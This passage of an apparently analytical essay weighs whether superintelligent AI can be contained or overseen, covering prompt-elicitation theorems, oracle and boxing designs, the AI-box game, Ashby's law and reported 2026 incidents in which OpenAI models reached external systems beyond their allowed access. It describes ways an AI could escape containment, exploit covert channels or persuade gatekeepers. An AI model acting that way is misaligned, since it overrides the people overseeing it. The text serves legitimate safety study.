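A defence with a reported failure rate near zero may still be vulnerable to new attacks. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite 2025 work by Nasr and others, who designed attacks specifically for 12 such defences. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. In Go, too, success against old attacks was a poor guide to success against new ones.

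Overall, these studies support the optimists' views about average performance and how much effort attacks take. They give much less support to the idea that greater capability will eliminate the last few failures, and even rare failures add up over billions of uses.

### Why a long enough prompt might bring out rare behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, offer a mathematical reason why those last failures might persist. They treat a language model as a mixture of two components:

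P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P is the probability that the model gives to a piece of text, P₋ is the probability under a badly behaved component, and P₊ is the probability under a well-behaved one. The model acts as if it chose one of these components before writing anything, with probability α of choosing the bad one. Each sentence also has a behaviour score, from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good.

The theorem needs these assumptions:

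- α is greater than zero, however small it is.
- The bad component stays bad. Whatever the prompt, the average score of its next sentence is at most some negative number γ.
- The components remain distinguishable. In text drawn from the bad component, each further sentence adds more than β, on average, to the logarithm of P₋/P₊.
- The model's weights are fixed, and the user can enter any text of the necessary length.

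Then for any ε > 0, some prompt of about (1/β)(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) sentences will bring the model's average score below γ + ε.

The proof works because a prompt is evidence about which character is speaking. After a prompt s, the odds of the bad component are

[α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(s) / P₊(s)].

A prompt made of typical bad sentences multiplies these odds by roughly e^β per sentence, so even very small odds soon become large. Wolf and colleagues estimate from experiments on Meta's Llama models that log(1/α) is between 18 and 30 and β is between 5 and 20. If log(1/α) = 20 (so α is about two in a billion), β = 10 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives (20 + 2.3 + 1.4)/10 ≈ 2.4, so three sentences are enough. If training made α a million times smaller, the formula would give about 3.8, so four sentences would be needed.

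To test the idea, the researchers trained a copy of Llama 2 to behave badly and used its writing as prompts for the ordinary, safety-trained version. That version began to behave badly after about three sentences, close to the formula's estimate. β was about five times larger for the safety-trained model than for the original, untuned one. The researchers conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out.

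The theorem proves less than people often say it does, which is that any behaviour with non-zero probability can be brought out by some prompt. A model could ignore its prompt and make each sentence abusive with an independent probability of one in a million. Abuse would then have non-zero probability, but no prompt would make it more likely. The theorem does not apply to this model because it has no persistently abusive component. If it had one with weight α, the probability of an unbroken run of abuse would never drop below α, however long the run. Instead, the probability of n abusive sentences in a row is (1/1,000,000)^n, which soon drops below any fixed positive number as n grows.

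Removing a behaviour entirely, in the theorem's sense, therefore means making α exactly zero, so that no bad character remains for a prompt to bring out. Individual bad sentences may still be possible. Training that only makes the character rarer is not enough, and no amount of sampling can distinguish a tiny α from zero.

A developer could also try to make one of the other assumptions false. Limiting the length of prompts would work in principle, but the estimates above suggest a limit of only a few sentences. The developer could instead teach the model that abusive text in a prompt comes from the user and calls for a polite answer. The good component would then give such prompts a higher probability too, so β would be smaller, and if it shrank towards zero the guarantee of a short bad prompt would disappear. A more capable model might learn this better. But the theorem has no term for capability,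 so it doesn't show whether more capable models are safer.

### Are safe policies too rare to find?

Jasper Yao (2025) makes much stronger claims in *The Alignment Trap*, arguing that safe policies have measure zero. A policy is a rule that turns inputs into actions, and here a neural network's weights determine the policy. A set of policies has measure zero if the weights that produce them take up no volume in the space of all possible weights, just as a line takes up no area on a sheet of paper. Weights chosen at random would then have zero probability of producing a safe policy.

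Yao defines a safety margin M(w) for a network with weights w, and counts the network as safe if M(w) is at least ε. The proof assumes that M is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the weights changes the margin only slightly. Yao then argues that a tiny change in the weights can always push a safe network's margin below ε, so the set of safe weights has no volume.

This step fails for any network with some margin to spare. If M(w) = 2ε, continuity guarantees a small ball of weights around w in which the margin stays above ε. Every network in that ball is safe, and the ball has nonzero volume. For example, if a car must start braking at least 30 metres before a junction, a setting of 40 metres is safe, and so is every setting from 35 to 45. The paper's own simulation also fits poorly with its claim. Of 50,000 simple policies chosen at random, only 186 (0.372%) fell below its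 hazard threshold, but a set of measure zero would be expected to contain none.

Even if safe policies did have measure zero, designers and training could still find them, because neither picks weights at random. Suppose a network has two weights and is safe only when both are zero. That is a single point in the plane of possible weights, so it has measure zero. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that reduces an error score. If the score is w₁² + w₂² and the weights start at (3, 4), the gradient is (6, 8), and subtracting half the gradient from the weights gives (0, 0). A designer could also set both weights to zero directly.

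Yao also argues that a typical smooth training path would miss such a thin set, just as two random lines in space usually miss each other. But this argument takes the thinness of the safe set as an axiom, and training steers the path towards a target, so the path is not typical in the relevant sense. Another argument in the paper is based on counting functions. With four yes-or-no inputs there are 65,536 possible yes-or-no functions, so if only one is safe, safe functions are very rare. But if the safe function is the one that always outputs "no", a programmer can still write it in one line.

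The difficulty is choosing the training target. Training favors policies that score higher, so someone has to find a score on which safe policies do best. Finding one may be extremely hard when the system being trained is a superintelligence, but that depends little on the size of the set of safe policies.

### Are failure points everywhere?

A universal approximator is a system that can imitate any continuous function as closely as desired, given enough parts. In *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, Yao (2025) claims that any useful network, if it is expressive enough, has "catastrophic" points in every region of possible inputs, however small. Yao concludes that perfect control is impossible.

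"Catastrophic" here means that a small change in the input causes a sharp change in the output, which need not be harmful. For example, a self-driving car should change its behaviour sharply when a traffic light turns red. The argument does not show that harmful changes are dense, which it would have to do to reach a conclusion about safety.

The mathematics also has problems. For the most common networks, Yao counts the creases where one straight piece of the function meets another. The function max(0, x) has a crease at x = 0, but moving x by 0.01 never changes the output by more than 0.01. Any such network also has finitely many pieces, so there are whole regions without creases. For smooth networks, the paper relies on a theorem by the mathematician Hassler Whitney, but Whitney showed that a typical smooth map from one plane to another has folds along curves and cusps at isolated points,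 so most of the plane has neither.

The argument also relies on an unjustified step from what a type of network can represent to what a trained network does represent. Universal approximators can imitate very unstable functions, but they can also imitate a constant function, so their flexibility doesn't show that any particular trained network is unstable.

The paper's best evidence is experimental. Researchers have found that many kinds of neural network are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that make a network give a badly wrong answer. Like the Go games, these examples are a good reason to expect hidden weaknesses in a new system until someone has searched hard for them.

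## Could a superintelligent system be kept in isolation and still be useful?

Developers who cannot rule out hidden faults in a system might rely on containment. They could run it in a locked room, on a computer with no network connection, and let nothing out except answers to questions. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) treats "boxing" and "confinement" as other names for containment.

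The usual objection is that the system's answers are enough to cause trouble, because people would act on them. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) discuss this danger for an oracle, an AI that can only answer questions. They point out that even in a perfect box, a skilled oracle might trick or persuade people into giving it more control. Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom had raised the same concern in 2012, including the possibility that an oracle's answers could subtly change the world in ways that later lead to its release. Stronger containment does not remove this danger, because the oracle must give people answers to be useful.

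### The confinement problem

Computer scientists faced a version of this problem long before any AI was powerful enough to need confining. Lampson (1973) asked in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* how a customer could run someone else's program on private data without the data leaking to the program's owner. For example, a firm renting a payroll program might worry that it would report salaries to a rival.

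Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds. The program might leave data in storage that an outsider can read. It might encode data in a legitimate channel, such as the amount it bills for its services. Or it might use a covert channel, one not intended for communication, such as its effect on the computer's speed. Total isolation would stop all three, but Lampson called it "quite impractical" because even routine requests to the operating system can leak data.

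Lampson's alternative was masking, in which the customer determines everything that the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. This works for a bill, because the vendor can publish a price formula and the customer can calculate the amount. If full masking takes too many resources, the customer can accept a small leak and limit its size. Lampson thought a trustworthy operating system was possible, but doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex one.

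Masking cannot make a superintelligence's answers safe. It works for a bill because the customer can calculate the bill in advance, but anyone who could work out the superintelligence's answers in advance would not need to ask for them. The overseers might close the covert channels, but they have to leave the legitimate one open and can only limit how much it carries. They are also worse off than the customer because the payroll program needs an outside accomplice to decode its message, while an AI's answers can influence people who don't realize they are receiving anything more than answers.

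### Persuading the gatekeeper

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, argued that confinement is "intrinsically impractical". He was replying to Eric Drexler, who had suggested that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. Vinge compared such a machine to a person imprisoned at home who can exchange only a little data with masters who think a million times more slowly. At that rate, ten years of thinking for the prisoner would take just over five minutes of the masters' time. Vinge had little doubt that within a few years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to free the prisoner.

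If the system were only faster than its masters, they could slow it down, since they own the computer. David Chalmers made this point in 2010 about AI systems in simulated worlds. But slowing the system would make it less useful, and Vinge thought speed was only the weak form of superhuman intelligence.

Chalmers considered confining an AI to a simulation from which nothing can leak out. But people could learn from the simulation only by observing it, which would let information out. An AI that knew enough about human psychology could then behave in ways that led its observers to release it. To prevent this, the builders would also have to stop information getting in. They could not talk to the AI or give it human writings, and they would have to keep clues about themselves out of the simulated world's design. Chalmers concluded that a superintelligence that wanted to get out almost certainly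 would. He still recommended simulated worlds for earlier, weaker systems, which people could study there for a while before deciding whether to let them out.

Some people say that nothing an AI could type would persuade them to release it. In 2002 Yudkowsky challenged two of them to a role-play. Yudkowsky played the AI, and the other player, the gatekeeper, would receive $10 in the first game or $20 in the second for keeping the AI in its box through at least two hours of text chat. Both gatekeepers let it out. Yudkowsky's later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, reports three more games, played after people had offered thousands of dollars as stakes. Yudkowsky won the first and lost the other two.

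These results are weak evidence about real containment, and Yudkowsky calls them "strictly anecdotal evidence". Even if the five gatekeepers had been a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the underlying success rate would run from about 15% to 95%. The players also agreed to reveal nothing except the outcome, so nobody else can examine the arguments.

The rules Yudkowsky wrote down after the second game leave out precautions a real laboratory could take. The gatekeeper decides alone and may not consult a committee. The AI player also decides the result of any test, so if the gatekeeper tries the AI's cancer cure on patients, the AI player decides whether they recover. But a human was playing the AI, and the rules banned real bribes and threats. Other people have since played the game, and *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is one gatekeeper's account. The games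 refute the claim that no words could change a determined gatekeeper's mind, at least when letting the AI out has no real consequences.

### How much twenty answers can carry

Overseers could make persuasion harder by allowing only yes-or-no answers. Each answer doubles the number of possible messages, so with twenty answers the system can send any one of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, messages. If the system may also decline to answer, each question has three possible responses, and the total rises to 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion.

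Whether a million possible messages is a lot depends on how people use them. Five yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out a letter of the alphabet, since 2⁵ = 32, so twenty answers can spell any four-letter word, which gives the system very little room to make an argument. But twenty answers can also pick out one compound from a library of a million. If a laboratory has already decided to make whichever compound the system picks and give it to patients, one dangerous compound in the library is enough for a disaster, even though the system sends no more information than it would in a four-letter word.

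Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a low-bandwidth oracle, which must choose from a list of answers that people have good reason to think are all safe. Combining such answers can make them unsafe. Suppose people trust any five-bit message, where a bit is one yes-or-no answer, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs ten bits. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each oracle has only 32 messages to choose from, but together they can produce 1,024 combinations, which nobody has checked. Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow this only if people can verify the first half before they ask for the second. They also require that an oracle optimize only for the reward for its next answer, since otherwise it could spread a dangerous message over many answers that look harmless.

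A narrow channel also makes the system much less useful. At five bits a character, an explanation of 3,000 characters (about a page) takes 15,000 yes-or-no answers, or more than ten days at one answer a minute. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, accept that limiting an AI to a few multiple-choice questions would stop it from talking its way out, but say that the limit would severely reduce its usefulness and make it much harder to develop and study.

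### When the answer changes the outcome

An oracle can influence events without intending to. Suppose people ask it whether a bank will fail this week, and everyone believes the answer. "Yes" starts a run on the bank and "no" prevents one, so either answer comes true and a single bit determines whether the bank fails. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider such questions the worst to ask a low-bandwidth oracle.

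They studied a milder case in a small simulation where an oracle predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the oracle's prediction becomes public, the company's profit is 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 if the oracle predicts 6. A prediction of 10.5 would be exactly right, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. An oracle rewarded for accurate public predictions would therefore do best to predict 10.5, raising the profit by 75%.

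Their solution is a counterfactual oracle. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system waits to see what happens and scores the answer. The rest of the time, the oracle gets no reward and people switch it off before they read what it wrote. Its reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 if not, F is the true value, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a score such as −(F − o)², which is highest on average when o is the expected value of F. Only unread answers can earn anything, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing its readers. Its best answer is what it would expect to happen if nobody saw the prediction.

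In the simulation, the oracle's error fell to zero for unread predictions but not for public ones. It would keep predicting 6 for the company that then made 7.8. That error is acceptable for some questions, but people can ask only questions that an automatic system can score. To learn whether a medical treatment works, for example, they must test it whenever the oracle's answer is erased.

Both designs assume the oracle wants exactly the reward its designers defined. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin shows that training does not always produce such a system. The counterfactual design also fails if the oracle can manipulate the automatic scorer. The safety of these oracles therefore depends partly on their motives, but the uncontainability argument is about systems with bad motives.

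### The price of a stronger box

Babcock and colleagues grade containment measures by how much of a burden they impose. Light measures, such as an off-switch within easy reach, are about as burdensome as using a software library. Medium ones noticeably reduce performance or slow development, and heavy ones severely reduce the system's usefulness. They thought that light measures were enough for the research of 2016 but unlikely to be enough for an AI that had shown it could improve itself.

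Most earlier proposals were burdensome, including the protocol that Yampolskiy (2011) put forward in *Leakproofing the singularity* in answer to Chalmers. Its stated aim was only to delay possible harm while people benefited from the superintelligence. Babcock and colleagues doubted that competitive projects would accept such burdens. Vinge had similarly objected to building strict rules into the machine, arguing that safe machines would be clearly less able than unrestricted ones and that competition would favour the dangerous kind.

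According to Babcock and colleagues, a good container should not only keep the system in but also protect the records of each test from tampering, make every run repeatable, and restore the hardware to a clean state afterwards. Disconnecting the computer from all networks does none of these additional things. Disconnection is also harder than it sounds, because developers may make unplanned connections to get round technical problems. Testing is a further difficulty, because "the tests that would reveal whether testing is safe are not necessarily safe themselves".

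Babcock and colleagues also describe how a system could leave its container even if escape is not its goal. They imagine a very capable AI whose only goal is a high score in the video game *Super Mario Brothers*. It has no reason to distinguish the game's rules from its bugs, and it finds bugs that give much higher scores. If faults in the software around the game allow higher scores still, it has the same reason to use them, and it could end up running freely on the host computer.

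### Failures of containment in 2026

Several incidents at OpenAI in 2026 tested containment in practice. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a November article in the magazine Information Age, reports that the Australian government did not hear of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

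In August OpenAI announced that it was tightening its restrictions on what models could reach from its research systems. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cybersecurity tests. OpenAI also slowed its model development, pausing some training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules.

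About a month later, a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can also stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That is fast enough for many purposes, but Vinge's prisoner, who thinks a million times faster than the guards, would experience 35 seconds as more than a year.

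A containment failure can have several causes, which call for different remedies:

- A software fault lets a system through a barrier that should have stopped it, whether or not the system was trying to get out. Engineers can repair the fault.
- Human permission means that someone gives the system access, perhaps by mistake, through a carelessly written rule, or because the system persuaded them. Repairing software does not help, but a second approver might.
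- Deliberate evasion means that the system recognises a limit and acts in order to get round it. Closing one route may then just send it looking for another.

The causes can overlap, since a system may deliberately exploit a software fault. Investigators can't identify the cause just from the fact that a model gained internet access. They also need records of what the model was trying to do, which is one reason a container must protect its logs. In the Medicare case, the agent could already reach the portal over a network, so the last barrier was the portal's own security, which OpenAI did not run.

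None of these systems was a superintelligence. Overseers should not trust a barrier that fails against today's models to contain much more capable ones, but even a barrier that holds gives them little evidence of how it would do against a superintelligence. The incidents show that a well-funded developer can lose containment more than once in a year, even after a warning. Control did not fail altogether, because people could still stop the models, look for the fault and strengthen the barriers.

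### Isolation, short tasks, limited knowledge and checked answers

Defenders of containment can reply that it can involve more than a single box with a single gatekeeper. Physical isolation removes whole classes of risk, and it limits the system's usefulness least during training and testing, when nobody outside needs the output. Engineers can also prove some properties of the barrier's software, although a proof covers only the channels they have thought to include. But isolation during development only postpones the problem, because people will eventually want to use the finished system.

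Overseers could also give the system only short tasks and erase its memory after each one. Lampson required a confined program to be "memoryless", and *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) lists resetting an oracle after every question as a defence against long campaigns of manipulation. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives evidence that longer tasks bring more risk. It reports that a model trained for long tasks had more chances to take unwanted actions because it was so persistent. In limited use by staff, the model failed in new ways that tests had not caught, and OpenAI suspended access to it. The same persistence let it solve hard, open-ended problems, so allowing only short tasks would give up some of the most valuable work. Resets also work less well if people paste the system's old answers into new questions, because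 that gives it back a memory.

Limiting what the system knows would make manipulation harder, because it is hard to deceive people you know nothing about. This is hardly practical for a language model trained on much of human writing, but it could suit a system that works only on mathematics. Bostrom doubts that limiting knowledge would hold back a superintelligence for long, because such a system might infer a great deal from very little evidence.

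Mathematics also shows how much checking can help. If an oracle writes a proof in a suitable formal language, a simple program can check every step and report only whether the proof is valid. The overseers never need to read the proof, and the oracle cannot get a false theorem approved unless the checker has a flaw. They receive only one bit, but that bit could settle a famous problem. Few answers are so easy to check. A design for a new drug may look fine to every expert, yet the drug may harm people ten years later. If the overseers accept only what they fully understand, they give up most of the advantage of asking something more intelligent than themselves.

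Combining these measures should make escape harder, even if each has gaps. Turchin (2021) models the best possible confinement on the safety engineering of nuclear power plants, which have several levels of defence. Turchin considers boxing a poor solution by itself, but thinks it could stop some treacherous AIs as an additional measure. Haider argues in *The Impossibility of AI Containment* that *complete* containment is impossible, and so also recommends managing the risk. One of Haider's reasons is the uncontainability proof by Alfonseca and colleagues. The practical argument does not need that proof, because it is about what people do with the system's answers.

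### Access or intelligence?

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) argues that a system's access is more dangerous than its intelligence. It expresses a system's impact as IKC + KC + C, where I is the system's intelligence, K its relevant knowledge and C the range of actions it can take, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If C is zero, the impact is zero, however intelligent the system is. A superintelligence with all the relevant knowledge but little access (I = 1, K = 1, C = 0.1) scores 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3. A much less intelligent system with the same knowledge and full access (I = 0.1, K = 1, C = 1) scores 0.1 + 1 + 1 = 2.1.

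The formula is a simplified picture, not a measurement, and it leaves out the main worry about a boxed superintelligence: that it could use a little access to get more. Luuk addresses this separately, arguing that even a highly persuasive system gains little by winning over one employee if critical actions require a physical key or approval from several people through independent channels.

In Luuk's simulations, agents search for useful discoveries among many useless ones, and a more intelligent agent wastes less time on the useless ones. A superintelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one in a purely digital setting, but only 2.8 times as fast when some steps required a slow authorisation. One would expect this from a fixed delay. If one team needs 90 days and another needs 10, the second is nine times as fast, but a 30-day wait for approval makes it only three times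 as fast (40 days against 120). The simulated agents could not forge an approval or talk someone into giving it, so the result shows how much a checkpoint slows a superintelligence that cannot get round it. Critics of containment doubt that such a checkpoint exists.

Luuk concedes that access limits are weakest in purely digital settings, where a system can try things at computer speed and may act before anyone responds. Luuk also concedes that commercial pressure works against these limits, because customers want systems that can do many things without waiting for approval.

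Luuk's larger concession is that if every sufficiently complex system has a flaw leading to critical authority, and a superintelligence will find it, then "control-based safety is ultimately futile" and only alignment is left. But Luuk denies that this premise follows from superintelligence alone. The system would have to locate such a flaw, obtain the information and access to exploit it, and act before people could respond. Whether it could do all this depends on how people had built the particular barrier. This is a good reply to the claim that no barrier could ever hold, but it doesn't help overseers find out whether their own barrier has such a flaw before a superintelligence starts looking for one.

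## Can a weaker overseer control a more capable system?

The arguments from uncontainability and unverifiability share the premise that a less capable party eventually loses to a more capable one. The system either escapes in a way its overseers could not foresee or has a fault they could not detect. There is some historical support for this premise. According to *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical analogies for AI, a much smarter and better organised newcomer typically rebuilds its surroundings to suit itself, and the original inhabitants cannot undo the change.

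But the premise is not true of every contest. In the game Counting-to-21, two players take turns adding between one and four to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can say 1 and then bring the count to 6, 11, 16 and 21, whatever the opponent does. A child who knows this and moves first would beat a superintelligence that kept to the rules. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models write programs to play the game. More capable models wrote better programs until they found the winning strategy, after which extra capability made no difference.

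Anyone who relies on the premise therefore has to show that overseeing an AI is not like Counting-to-21. One attempt comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, set out the law of requisite variety in a 1956 textbook. The variety of something is the number of different states it can be in, usually expressed as a logarithm. Under the law, a regulator can hold a variable steady only if it has enough different responses to the disturbances that would otherwise change that variable.

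Suppose a heater has three settings and is meant to keep a room at 20°C. The table gives the room's temperature for each combination of weather and setting.

| Weather | Heater off | Heater low | Heater high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20°C | 25°C | 30°C |
| Cold | 15°C | 20°C | 25°C |
| Blizzard | 10°C | 15°C | 20°C |

With all three settings, the room can always be at 20°C. If the high setting stops working, a blizzard leaves the room at 15°C or below. No cleverness in choosing between the other two settings can help, because each setting gives a different temperature in each kind of weather. Two settings can therefore bring at most two kinds of weather to the same temperature. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the general formula:

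V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(E) is the variety left in the variable people care about, V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, and V(R) is the variety of the regulator's responses. K is the variety absorbed by passive buffering, such as insulation. With three kinds of weather, two settings and no insulation, V(E) is at least log₂3 − log₂2 ≈ 0.58 bits, which is more than zero, so the temperature must vary.

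A second entry on the same site, Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Requisite Variety*, states a stronger version of the law, which the counting argument behind the table doesn't support. In this version, the regulator needs at least as much variety as the whole system it regulates. Human overseers could not meet this requirement, because they would need at least as many responses as a superintelligence has possible behaviours. But the counting argument covers only disturbances that affect a chosen variable, and people can choose a simple one. For example, the online guide *Ashby’s law of requisite variety* represents the state of a tennis match by its game, set and match scores, leaving out the individual strokes.

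The argument also assumes that the same response never gives the same result for two different disturbances. Cutting the power to a computer breaks this assumption, because the computer shuts down no matter what the AI running on it was planning. This one response could therefore deal with a billion different plans.

The law matters more if the table is incomplete. An AI that had already copied itself to another computer would add a row in which cutting the power does not help. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) points out that people may not know all the relevant variety in advance, and that an adequate response may not remain adequate.

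Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. Their example is a heating system powerful enough for its room but configured never to run at full power. They describe how a delivery company influences its drivers through constraints and incentives, without steering the trucks itself. Overseers could likewise restrict what an AI does with its abilities, which would reduce the variety of behavior they have to handle.

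### Does a good regulator need a complete model?

Conant and Ashby (1970) proved a related theorem in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. In their summary, a regulator that is "maximally both successful and simple" must be isomorphic with (have the same structure as) the system it regulates. If overseers therefore needed a complete model of a superintelligence, they would presumably have to be superintelligent themselves.

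The proof requires much less. It measures success by the entropy of the outcome, which is zero if the outcome never varies and rises as the outcome becomes less predictable. Suppose a regulator sometimes produces 20°C and sometimes 15°C in the same weather. It could lower the entropy by always producing whichever of the two is more common overall, so the best regulator produces only one outcome in each state. If two settings would produce that outcome, the regulator can drop one, which makes it simpler. The result is a rule assigning one response to each state. For the heater, the rule is "off" in mild weather, "low" in cold weather and "high" in a blizzard.

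This rule is the "model", and it contains no meteorology. It doesn't need to distinguish every state. If sleet also called for the high setting, the rule could treat sleet and blizzards alike. Chin and colleagues interpret the theorem this way, as requiring a model that captures the features necessary for control. According to Psych Safety's *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby's textbook even covers the regulation of systems too large for anyone to know completely.

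The theorem also doesn't take into account whether the outcome is good, so a regulator that always kept the room at 50°C would have a perfect score. It describes only the best and simplest regulator, and a worse one might be good enough.

More importantly for AI, the theorem assumes that the regulator can tell which state the system is in. An overseer that can only respond "allow" or "stop" needs only to distinguish safe states from unsafe ones, but even that may be extremely hard. Checking whether a cable is connected is easy, but checking whether a thousand pages of advice contain a subtle trap could require as much expertise as writing them. The two cybernetic results don't determine how hard it is to recognise danger, so they leave the premise unproved.

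### Is predicting a superintelligence the same as matching it?

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers a proof that people cannot "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a system smarter than they are, even if they know its final goals:

1. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. The person could then make the same decisions.
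3. The person would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

At most, this argument rules out predicting every decision. Someone who could predict nine decisions in ten would still be unable to match the system on the tenth, so there is no contradiction. Step 3 also fails if the person has a copy of the program, the program is deterministic and its inputs are known. The person can then run the copy to see what the system will do, which takes no special intelligence. This isn't much help to overseers, because they would have to run a superintelligence before knowing whether it was safe to run.

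Yampolskiy's own examples include Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its developers did not know which moves it would make, but they could predict that it would try to win. A spectator who can't foresee the moves in a chess match can still predict that a much stronger player will probably win. But by the same reasoning, if a much more capable AI's goals conflict with its overseers' goals, the overseers will probably lose.

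The spectator can also predict with certainty that a bishop starting on a light square will never stand on a dark one. The rules guarantee this however strong the player is. Overseers need predictions of this type, and the unpredictability proof does not rule them out. If safety meant keeping a bishop off dark squares, it would be guaranteed even though nobody could predict a single move, so Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability makes 100% safe AI impossible does not follow. Haider's definition of complete control has a similar problem because it requires full predictability as well as total adherence to safety requirements. Under that definition, someone who can close a chess program at any time still does not completely control it, because they cannot predict its moves.

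People do not know all the rules of the real world. Yampolskiy quotes a discussion that contrasts chemistry with human psychology. Chemists understand reactions well enough to be confident that even an arbitrarily smart agent could not turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents. Human psychology is much less well understood, and new ways of exploiting it have often surprised people. A superintelligence might therefore find methods of persuasion that people could not imagine beforehand or recognise when they saw them.

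Yampolskiy accepts that people can often predict a system's overall behaviour without knowing the intermediate steps. He cites an example from physics by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some processes are predictable in outline even though nobody can work out their exact details without simulating every step.

### Aguirre's slow chief executive

A different case for the premise comes from Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from AI. Aguirre (2025), in *Control Inversion*, defines meaningful human control by five properties:

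- **Comprehensibility:** people can understand the system.
- **Goal modification:** people can change its goals.
- **Behavioural boundaries:** people can set limits on what it does.
- **Decision override:** people can reverse its decisions.
- **Emergency shutdown:** people can turn it off.

Some of these properties demand much more of an overseer than others. Shutdown needs only one response, while comprehensibility could require following reasoning that no human can follow. Losing one property can also undermine another, since people who do not understand what a system is doing may not know when to shut it down.

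Aguirre argues that control would put people in conflict with an entity that is faster, more strategic and more capable than they are. He adds that competition and economic pressure push developers to delegate more to their systems. He also argues that even a perfectly aligned superintelligence would differ so much from people in speed, complexity and depth of thought that human control of it would be impossible or meaningless.

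Aguirre illustrates this with a chief executive who experiences time at one fiftieth of the rate of a rapidly growing company. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, 400 hours pass at the company, or nearly 17 days. A full year at the company takes 7.3 of the executive's days. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in his newsletter *Import AI 435* that the staff would likely bypass the executive and take as much authority as they can, because they mean well but cannot wait for every decision.

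Ordinary executives also know less than their staff about most of the company's work. Aguirre told the podcast Clearer Thinking that employees may disagree with a chief executive about many things and still follow orders. So the slow executive's main disadvantage is speed. Chin and colleagues treat speed as a kind of variety, because a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year cannot regulate a room, however powerful its heater.

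The analogy is a persuasive argument against having people approve every decision, but people can also control a system by setting the conditions under which it decides. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) predicts that this will become more common as AI gets faster, with people keeping authority over goals, operating limits and procedures for intervening. Shareholders already control companies in a similar way, since they can replace the board even if they meet only once a year. But they depend on auditors and courts that work at the same speed as the company. A superintelligence's auditors might have to be other AI systems, which would need overseers too.

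Not everything would happen fifty times faster, either. Luuk argues that major technological breakthroughs depend on physical experiments that take months or years, so even a superintelligence would gain new abilities slowly. This would give people more time to respond to some dangers, but would not help much against persuasion or hacking.

Aguirre, by contrast, expects a fast transition to superintelligence, partly because AI systems could improve themselves. The premise that a weaker party always loses to a stronger one gives some reason to doubt this, because it would apply to AIs too. The economist Joshua Gans, whom Yampolskiy quotes, argues that an AI that switches on a more powerful AI faces a control problem of its own. An AI that cared about its own goals would therefore have a reason not to build a stronger successor unless it could align it.

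Aguirre does not claim that control is impossible in principle. *Control Inversion* allows that extremely careful development of formally verified systems might lead to a controlled superintelligence, but only with a near-complete reversal of current priorities and practices.

### When checking is easier than producing

The best reply to the premise is that people can often check work they could not have produced. For example, people may be unable to find the two prime factors of a very large number, but they can check two proposed factors by multiplying them on a phone.

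Interactive proofs extend this idea to claims too long to check directly. A verifier with little computing power questions an untrusted prover with unlimited computing power. One such method, by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, checks a sum. For example, the prover might claim that f(x, y) = xy + 2x + 1 adds up to 9 over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1.

1. The prover adds up the cases y = 0 and y = 1 while leaving x open, and sends the result, 5x + 2. The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 2 and 7, add up to 9.
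2. The verifier picks a random whole number from 0 to 999 for x, say 10. Since 5 × 10 + 2 = 52, the prover must now show that f(10, 0) + f(10, 1) = 52.
3. The prover sends f(10, y), which is 10y + 21. The verifier checks that 21 + 31 = 52.
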